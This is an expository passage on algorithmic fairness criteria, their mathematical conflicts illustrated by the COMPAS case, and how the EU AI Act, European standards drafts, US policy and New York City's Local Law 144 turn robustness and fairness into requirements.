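P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it. A lender could choose carefully among men and more or less at random among women and still satisfy the criterion, which can happen without malice if it has little data on women. And if the groups default at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction. They propose equalised odds instead:

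P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. In the lending example, these are the applicants who would repay, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

Predictive parity starts from the prediction instead of the outcome:

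P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

A flag then means the same thing in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. The lender flagged 250 applicants, 150 of whom defaulted, so its PPV was 60%.

Calibration is the equivalent for a classifier that gives each person a risk score S. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as

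P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to default, whatever their group. Many researchers also require the score to match the actual default rate, so that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 default. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because among people above the cut-off, one group may have much higher scores than another.

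All of these criteria depend on how one divides people into groups. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 20% for each race and each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find no disparity, although two of the groups have three times the false positive rate of the other two.

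### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition that does not use group statistics at all. Their principle is to treat similar people similarly, so outputs may differ no more than the people do:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the people are for the task. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. A sharp cut-off violates this condition because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. A lottery with equal chances for everyone satisfies it, so Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with a measure of how useful the decisions are.

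Dwork and colleagues describe access to the similarity measure d as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could set it in public, subject to revision. It is unclear, for example, whether two equally careful applicants count as similar if discrimination has left one of them with less in savings. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes judging similarity in a hypothetical world without the unjust differences. The two applicants would then count as similar, but somebody would have to work out what their savings would have been in that world.

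Counterfactual fairness uses a hypothetical world too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

where X stands for everything else known about the person, and A←a′ means that someone sets the group to a′ and lets all the consequences follow. In words, the prediction would have been the same if this person had belonged to another group.

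"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that notices drivers of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses car colour and ignores race will overcharge that group. To be counterfactually fair, it has to use race as well, so that it can separate out the part of the preference for red that comes from aggression. In a simple linear model, including both colour and race is enough.

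The insurer can do this only because the example specifies what causes what. Real cases don't come with that information, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. For example, two analysts who disagree about whether a female applicant would have had the same degree or the same employment gap if she had been a man can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision.

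### One tool, two verdicts

The best-known dispute about these criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its journalists obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted every score above 4 as a flag for reoffending.

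| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, so the tool failed equalised odds by a wide margin. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that false positive rates were the wrong test. It pointed out that the tool came close to predictive parity, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica answered that predictive parity reflected the perspective of the company's customers, mainly judges,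 and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals saw the tool very differently.

Neither result depends much on the details of the analysis. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at 7. She found the scores roughly calibrated by race as well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake in constructing the dataset raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high, but correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its case.

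COMPAS was not calibrated by sex, however. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Unawareness therefore harms women in this case, although it might seem to protect them. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

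### Why the criteria conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by building a better-balanced tool, for reasons of arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, and call the false negative rate FNR. Then pN people will reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

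FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova points out that, by this identity, two groups with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates.

For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them along with 150 others, and its false positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people will reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them along with 60 others, and its false positive rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%.

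Equalising the error rates instead creates a different disparity, in how often flags are correct. With a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, a flag would be correct 82% of the time in the first group and 54% of the time in the second. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take flags less seriously in the second group.

In the Broward County data, most of the gap in false positive rates comes from different base rates. If the tool's PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, and 17 points of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

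Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: within each group, a fraction p of the people given a score of p will reoffend (calibration); the average score of people who will reoffend is the same in both groups; and the average score of people who will not reoffend is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

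The proof is short. Let h be the average score of those who will reoffend and l the average score of those who will not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × h + (1 − p) × l = p

which rearranges to (1 − p) × l = p × (1 − h). Suppose h and l are the same in both groups. If l is above zero, the equation has only one solution for p, so the base rates must be equal. If l is zero, h must be 1, and the scores are perfect. Nothing in this reasoning depends on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies equally to a human judge who estimates risks.

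### Choosing a criterion, or settling for less

One way to choose between the criteria is to look at whom each error harms. When a court detains a defendant who would not have reoffended, the defendant loses their freedom and perhaps a job. When it releases one who does reoffend, someone else becomes a victim. If the same score decides who gets a place on a support programme, a false positive does much less harm, and a false negative leaves someone without help. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) also concludes that the right criterion depends on context, and that a lack of calibration may be unfair in one case and not in another.

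This helps most when one kind of error is clearly worse. In bail decisions both kinds are serious, and knowing who suffers from each does not tell us how to weigh them. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. That range is wide enough to justify very different policies.

Another option is to accept small differences between groups, which works better the closer their base rates are. In Broward County, suppose the PPV and FNR for white defendants could each be up to 5 points lower than for Black defendants. The false positive rate for white defendants could then rise to 36%, still 9 points below the rate for Black defendants. With a tolerance of 10 points, the gap could close. In the invented example with base rates of 50% and 20%, a 10-point tolerance would raise the lower false positive rate only from 7.5%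 to 13%, compared with 30% in the other group. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three of their conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Tolerances can therefore resolve only small conflicts, and someone still has to justify their size.

### Do the criteria measure the wrong thing?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the conflict matters less than it seems, because most of the criteria are poor measures of fairness. They consider a rule that detains defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is above a threshold, which is the same for everyone. If society would accept the detention of four people to prevent one such crime, the threshold is 25%. This rule treats equally risky people alike, yet it usually produces different false positive rates for different groups. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants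 and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so a larger share of Black defendants had risks above any given threshold, including many who would not have reoffended.

To equalise false positive rates as efficiently as possible, a court would need to jail white defendants whose risk exceeds 17% and Black defendants whose risk exceeds 31%. It would then jail some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who posed a greater risk. This could also harm Black communities, since most violent crime is committed against people in the offender's own community.

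They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall for bad reasons. If a developer discards information that distinguishes high-risk from low-risk Black defendants, their scores bunch together below the threshold and the system flags fewer of them. In the Broward data, the two groups' rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance. The rate for Black defendants would also fall if police started arresting many Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them because they were low-risk. The group would then include more people who will not reoffend, even though the policy had harmed Black people.

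Calibration has also been criticised because it does not rule out deliberate discrimination. A bank that wants to turn away Black applicants can base its scores on postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still reject reliable Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

These are good reasons not to treat any single statistic as the definition of fairness. But the threshold rule is fair only if the scores reflect the real risks. Courts have data on arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same minor offence, the scores will overstate their risk, and a common threshold will treat them more harshly. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest predicting arrests for violence, where they expect less distortion. Every criterion that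 relies on recorded outcomes has the same flaw, so a calibration check on the same data cannot reveal it.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for a similar conclusion with a thought experiment, which *People are not coins* (2022) reconstructs. Each person receives a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses exactly that chance as the person's score. The people are then divided between two rooms, which stand for social groups. In room A, ten people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. The predictor flags everyone above 50%. Half the coins in each room should land heads, yet the expected false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and the PPVs are 90% and 60%. The scores reflect everything that can be known about how each coin will land and don't depend on the room, so it is hard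 to call the predictor unfair. In Hedden's own version, it violates every one of the eleven criteria he considers except calibration.

The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. But in the example the true chance is printed on each coin, whereas a court has to estimate it from institutional records, whose quality may differ between groups. Unequal error rates may then indicate a real problem. Similarly, according to a summary of *People are not coins* from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

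Hedden's exception for calibration can also be disputed. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that nobody considers a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Together with the postcode example, this suggests that calibration is a useful property of scores, but not sufficient for fairness and not clearly necessary for it.

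### Fairness beyond the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that all of these positions look only at the moment of decision, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. A risk tool that never made a mistake would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. But because Black defendants in the US are rearrested more often, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination, it would still send a larger share of them to jail. In his view, this punishes people for conditions that injustice created, while looking fair.

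In his alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, reformers first ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the usual methods are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should try to reduce the differences, for instance through access to education and housing, or make the decision less harmful, for instance by responding to high risk with something other than jail. They should ask whether an algorithm would help only after that.

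Green does not claim to refute the theorem. The criteria still conflict wherever base rates differ, but the conflict matters less if a high score no longer leads to incarceration. The weakness of his proposal is that housing policy takes years to change crime rates, while judges need some rule for deciding cases now. The proposal is therefore more useful to a legislature deciding whether to buy a risk tool than to an engineer setting its threshold.

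Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to the difference in reoffending, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately reflecting that difference. The disagreement is partly about whether "fair" describes a prediction or the policy that uses it. A prediction can be accurate for both groups while the policy is unjust. Because trustworthy AI concerns whether people have good reason to rely on a system, it has to cover both. Kusner and colleagues use a mathematical approach to reach a position closer to Green's. They argue that if race has affected the outcome itself, decisions should be based on a version of the outcome with that effect removed.

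### What the statistics leave out

The formal criteria are best suited to computational and statistical bias, one of NIST's three kinds, and can easily miss systemic bias. If police patrol some districts more heavily, the arrest records will reflect that, and a classifier can reproduce the pattern with equal error rates for all groups.

Human-cognitive bias could also affect how officials used COMPAS. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a "high risk" rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, and warned that officials might overlook this difference. Two judges who see the same label may also act on it differently, so the decisions can be unfair even if the scores are fair. To detect this, an auditor has to study the decisions as well as the scores.

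The counts also leave out people who cannot use the system, such as blind applicants whose screen readers don't work with an online loan form. NIST mentions the digital divide as a similar barrier.

Fairness also has a procedural side. The European Commission's Expert Group holds that people should be able to contest decisions made by an AI system or by the humans who operate it, and to seek redress. Two lenders could make identical decisions with identical error rates and still differ in fairness, because only one lets rejected applicants correct mistakes in their files.

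### When the output is text

If an employer uses a language model to sort applications, every criterion above applies unchanged. When the model writes text instead, some of the quantities the criteria need do not exist. For example, equalised odds requires a true outcome Y, which a story or a letter does not have. Testers can still compare how often the model answers factual questions correctly for speakers of different dialects, since those answers are right or wrong.

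For a model that writes stories, a rough equivalent of demographic parity is how often it portrays, say, doctors as women. A single story about a male doctor doesn't show this rate, so testers have to generate many stories and count. They also have to decide what the rate should be, which could be half or the actual proportion of women among doctors, whereas for loans demographic parity itself determines the target.

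Individual fairness needs two measures of distance, one between people (d) and one between outputs (D). For a yes-or-no decision, D is a difference in probability. For two recommendation letters, D involves tone and emphasis, so it is hard to find, as d already is.

A common shortcut for testing fairness is to swap a name or pronoun in the prompt and compare the replies, as Binkyte and colleagues do with "he" and "she". This resembles counterfactual fairness but covers less. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, anything the person's sex has affected, such as gaps in a career, must change too, whereas the swap leaves the CV as it is. A model could pass the test and still write weaker letters for women whose careers had been held back by discrimination.

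The swap test also assumes that the replies ought to match. Angelina Wang and colleagues dispute this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), arguing that a fair model should sometimes recognise differences between groups. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that gives a young man and a young woman the same answer about whether they can be drafted misinforms one of them. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions of fact like this one from questions of value, such as whether an insult harms members of one group more than members of another.

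Binkyte and colleagues' test allows for this by exempting differences that the task justifies. A tester can look up the law to see whether the exemption applies to the draft, but for the insult the tester has to decide which groups need more protection. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

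## How do laws and standards turn robustness and fairness into requirements?

Where definitions of robustness and fairness leave choices open, lawmakers can either specify a measure in the law, as New York City did for hiring software, or require an "appropriate" result and let companies, standards bodies and courts work out what that means. The European Union mostly took the second approach in the AI Act.

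The Act's duties on robustness and bias apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as machinery and medical devices (Annex I). Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and welfare. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name. An employer that buys a recruiting tool is a deployer and has fewer duties.

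### Robustness in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the level of robustness for which the system was tested.

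Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans can help meet this requirement. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pre-trained components (model poisoning), adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

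In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) translate these provisions into machine-learning terms. Paragraph 4 corresponds to robustness against unintended changes, such as noise and distribution shift, and paragraph 5 to robustness against an attacker. A provider that has tested its model only on blurred or unfamiliar images therefore has evidence that it meets paragraph 4 but hardly any that it meets paragraph 5.

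They also point out that the Act leaves central terms undefined and sets no thresholds. The Act regulates systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A car whose image classifier fails in fog may stay safe because it also uses radar, so a model's poor score does not determine whether the system complies.

Article 15 lacks two of the four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness. It lists some modifiers (faults, errors, attacks) and loosely specifies a target (consistent performance), but it specifies neither a domain nor a tolerance. Suppose a recruiting tool is 90% accurate on applicants from the country where its provider trained it and 84% accurate on applicants from another. The provider has to decide whether the other country belongs to the domain, and then whether a six-point drop is too large. The tool's intended purpose helps with the first decision, since a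 company that markets it across Europe can hardly test it in only one country, but Article 15 does not specify how large a drop is acceptable.

Recital 74 in the preamble, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) summarises it, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A defence that was good enough at release may therefore no longer be enough as the state of the art advances. The requirement is also ambiguous when all known defences against an attack are weak. A weak defence might then count as appropriate, or the conclusion might be that nobody should use such a system where the attack could do serious harm. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for this kind of judgment and would adjust the required measures in proportion to the risk.

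The phrase "as resilient as possible" is also a problem because, taken literally, it requires a provider to keep improving resilience even after the system is good enough to meet the "appropriate" standard. If extra resilience reduces accuracy, the most resilient system may no longer be accurate enough. Paragraph 4 makes more sense as a duty to do what is reasonable, though its wording is stronger than that.

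*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) likewise considers the definition of robustness and the related provisions too vague. Other publications have tried to turn them into procedures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs Article 15 with methods such as stress tests on extreme cases, checks for changes in the data, and deliberately injected faults. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* contains a checklist of yes-or-no items, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider can answer "yes" to this item even if the system did badly in the tests.

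### Feedback loops

If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 also requires its provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but last year's records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because the police patrolled the first more heavily. If a system sends patrols in proportion to those records, and the police record offences in proportion to their patrols, next year's records will again show 60 and 40. More data will not correct the error, because the system's decisions reproduce it each year.

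The rule in Article 15 doesn't clearly cover a company that sells a fixed model and trains the next version on data the first one influenced, although this creates the same feedback loop. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine their data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

### Fairness in Article 10 and discrimination law

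The Act addresses bias mainly through requirements on data, and no article requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of fairness. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the places and settings in which people will use the system.

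For the most part, the EU AI Act names robustness as a requirement, while fairness enters through data governance and existing discrimination law. *Recital 67* of the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading by presenting good data as a way to keep a system from becoming a source of prohibited discrimination. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and dataset quality among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, with no separate request for fairness. But the division isn't complete, because Article 9 also requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, and Article 13 requires them, where appropriate, to report how a system performs for specific groups.

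Good data may satisfy much of Article 10 without making a system's error rates equal across groups. In the previous section's invented example, a tool had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, but its false positive rates were 30% and 7.5%. This can happen even if every record is correct and both groups are well represented. The difference is a bias that the provider must mitigate if it is likely to harm fundamental rights or amount to prohibited discrimination, but Article 10 does not specify when that is the case.

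EU discrimination law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law sets no numerical limit on disparities, so a court considers both the size of a disparity and the reason for it. An employer might be able to justify a difference in selection rates caused by a language test for interpreters, but not the same difference caused by a language test for warehouse staff.

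Discrimination law has the advantage of applying to results. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. In France, the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta replied that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. That may well be true, but an accurate prediction of interest can still keep women from hearing about jobs as mechanics.

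The disadvantage is that somebody has to notice the discrimination first. The Facebook rulings followed an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group. An applicant rejected by a recruiting tool sees only that decision, not the selection rates for different groups. Article 10 is valuable mainly because it requires the provider to check for bias before anyone complains.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

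To compare groups, a provider needs to know who belongs to each one. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can compare men and women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

The original Article 10(5) therefore made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, had to be insufficient. Providers had to limit re-use of the data technically, control access to it, and not pass it on. They also had to delete the data once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first, and record why they needed it.

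In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Deployers of high-risk systems can now use it, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, deployers can also cause bias, and tools outside the high-risk category can still keep groups from public services. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, these additional users must meet the same safeguards and may use the data only where strictly necessary to prevent risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, or unlawful discrimination.

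Extending the exception to deployers is sensible, because an employer knows its own applicants and the provider usually doesn't. But the duty to delete makes repeated checks harder. A company that corrects a bias this year may have to collect the sensitive data again next year to check whether the bias has returned.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties in Articles 10 and 15 are not yet binding. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

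Missing standards were one of the reasons for the delay. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but then they have to show compliance without that presumption. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

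Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus merely bought time. The point about the Omnibus is mostly true of the provisions discussed here. The duty to examine data for bias is unchanged. The Act will now repeat an existing rule that products can meet its cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the preamble describes as a way to make that rule more visible. The wider permission to use sensitive data is a real change, and it already applies so that providers can look for bias before the duties begin.

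### How far the European standards have got

| Subject | Standard | Related duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15(5) | Draft submitted for comment in May 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10 | Draft opened for comment in October 2026 |
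| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | Under development |
| Robustness | None under that name in a July 2026 list | Article 15(1) and (4) | Unclear |

The last row is surprising because the Act names robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main European drafts, and none has robustness in its title. An earlier Portail Qualité list included "Accuracy and robustness" as part 2 of a standard on trustworthiness, but by July 2026 part 2 dealt with transparency. The list covers only major projects, and the work may continue under another title. Still, bias has a detailed public draft even though the Act has no fairness requirement, while the general duty of robustness has no equally visible draft.

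The cybersecurity draft is the most specific about attacks. The contents list in iTeh's *prEN 18282* has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Testers must identify the relevant attacks, design the tests and state their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can decide the result: in the linear model from the section on robustness, an attacker who knows the weights can compute the worst change at once, while one who sees only the decisions has to search for it.

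The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, but its introduction allows providers to use another technique when one is not reasonably attainable and justify this in their documentation. The introduction also states, realistically, that the measures do not guarantee resistance to all attacks. An auditor will therefore often have to assess a provider's reasons as well as its test results.

The draft on bias gives the most structure to the provider's choice. Providers must identify the groups at risk, beginning with the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must then choose and justify a metric for each risk and decide, before testing, how large an error they will accept. The technical documentation must include a record of these decisions, called a "bias profile". According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise all the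 metrics at once.

She adds that providers have to show that a system is acceptable, and that testers may not presume it is until someone proves otherwise. This burden of proof matters most when samples are small. Suppose a tool selects 32% of men and 30% of women, and the provider has set a tolerance of five percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −11 to +15 points. A conventional test would show no significant difference, and the provider might declare the tool fair. But the data are compatible with a gap three times the tolerance, so the tool has not been shown to be acceptable. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval runs from about −1 to +4.9 points, and the tool passes. A provider with too little data on a minority therefore can't use that lack of data as a defence.

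The draft also has weaknesses. Fixing a tolerance in advance stops a provider from changing it after seeing the results, but not from choosing a generous one at the start. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Its scope, as given in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the German standards body DIN, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. The words "in the context of the AI Act" presumably rule out a specification that permits unlawful discrimination, but companies still keep much of the power to decide which biases count.

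Few outsiders will be able to check how they use it. Napolitano points out that the bias profile is shared only between providers and authorities, and that most high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit need no external audit before release. The drafting process has drawn similar criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the issue with the Commission in November 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers October 2025 measures that allow the standards bodies to publish some drafts without a final formal vote. These measures may help meet the deadlines, but they also remove an opportunity to object to choices that are partly political.

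### What the international standards ask of a tester

Two existing international documents describe methods more concretely. ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, begins with an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The tester sets goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, and compares the results with the goals. A statistical method might measure accuracy on a sample of noisy images, while an empirical one might rely on field trials or expert judgment.

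The second part of the standard covers formal methods, which prove a property for every input within a stated domain. The tester has to define the domain and the property, such as stability or sensitivity (how much the output varies). The earlier calculation for a linear model was a small proof of stability. It showed that, for a case with a margin of 0.3, no change below 0.06 per input could alter the prediction. A tester can use the standard to help establish such a result, but somebody else has to decide whether 0.06 is enough.

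ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers the treatment of unwanted bias, but only in machine-learning systems for classification and regression (the prediction of numbers), according to the scope statement in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a catalogue of European AI standards. Organisations that follow it address bias throughout a system's life, from the first requirements to monitoring in use. It describes techniques that change the data, the training or the outputs. Like the standards on robustness, it provides methods and lets the organisation decide how much bias is acceptable.

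Neither document covers the free text that language models produce. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) was an early attempt to fill this gap by linking the Act's principles to technical requirements and then to existing language-model benchmarks. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention robustness. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruiting tool on such a model must still meet the full requirements of Articles 10 and 15 for that tool.

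### Voluntary guidance and ideological neutrality in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to these articles. NIST's framework, which lists the management of harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, is voluntary. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Earlier that year, NIST's AI Safety Institute had sent its research partners a new cooperation agreement that no longer listed "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

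An executive order of July 2025 applied a similar idea to government purchases by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build in. Neutrality in this sense concerns the content of a model's answers, whereas most fairness criteria concern how a system treats people. The two can conflict when, for example, a developer adjusts a model so that half the doctors in its stories are women. This meets one possible fairness target, but an agency might regard it as an ideological judgment, and the order gave no metric for deciding such cases.

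Federal discrimination law still applies to employers that use AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended the employment statute to expressly cover practices with a disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, so a vendor faces much the same liability in court but a smaller risk of a federal investigation.

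### A metric written into law: New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much narrower and much more precise. Employers may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

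impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 200 men (50%). The impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to select 80 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it risks a discrimination claim under other laws.

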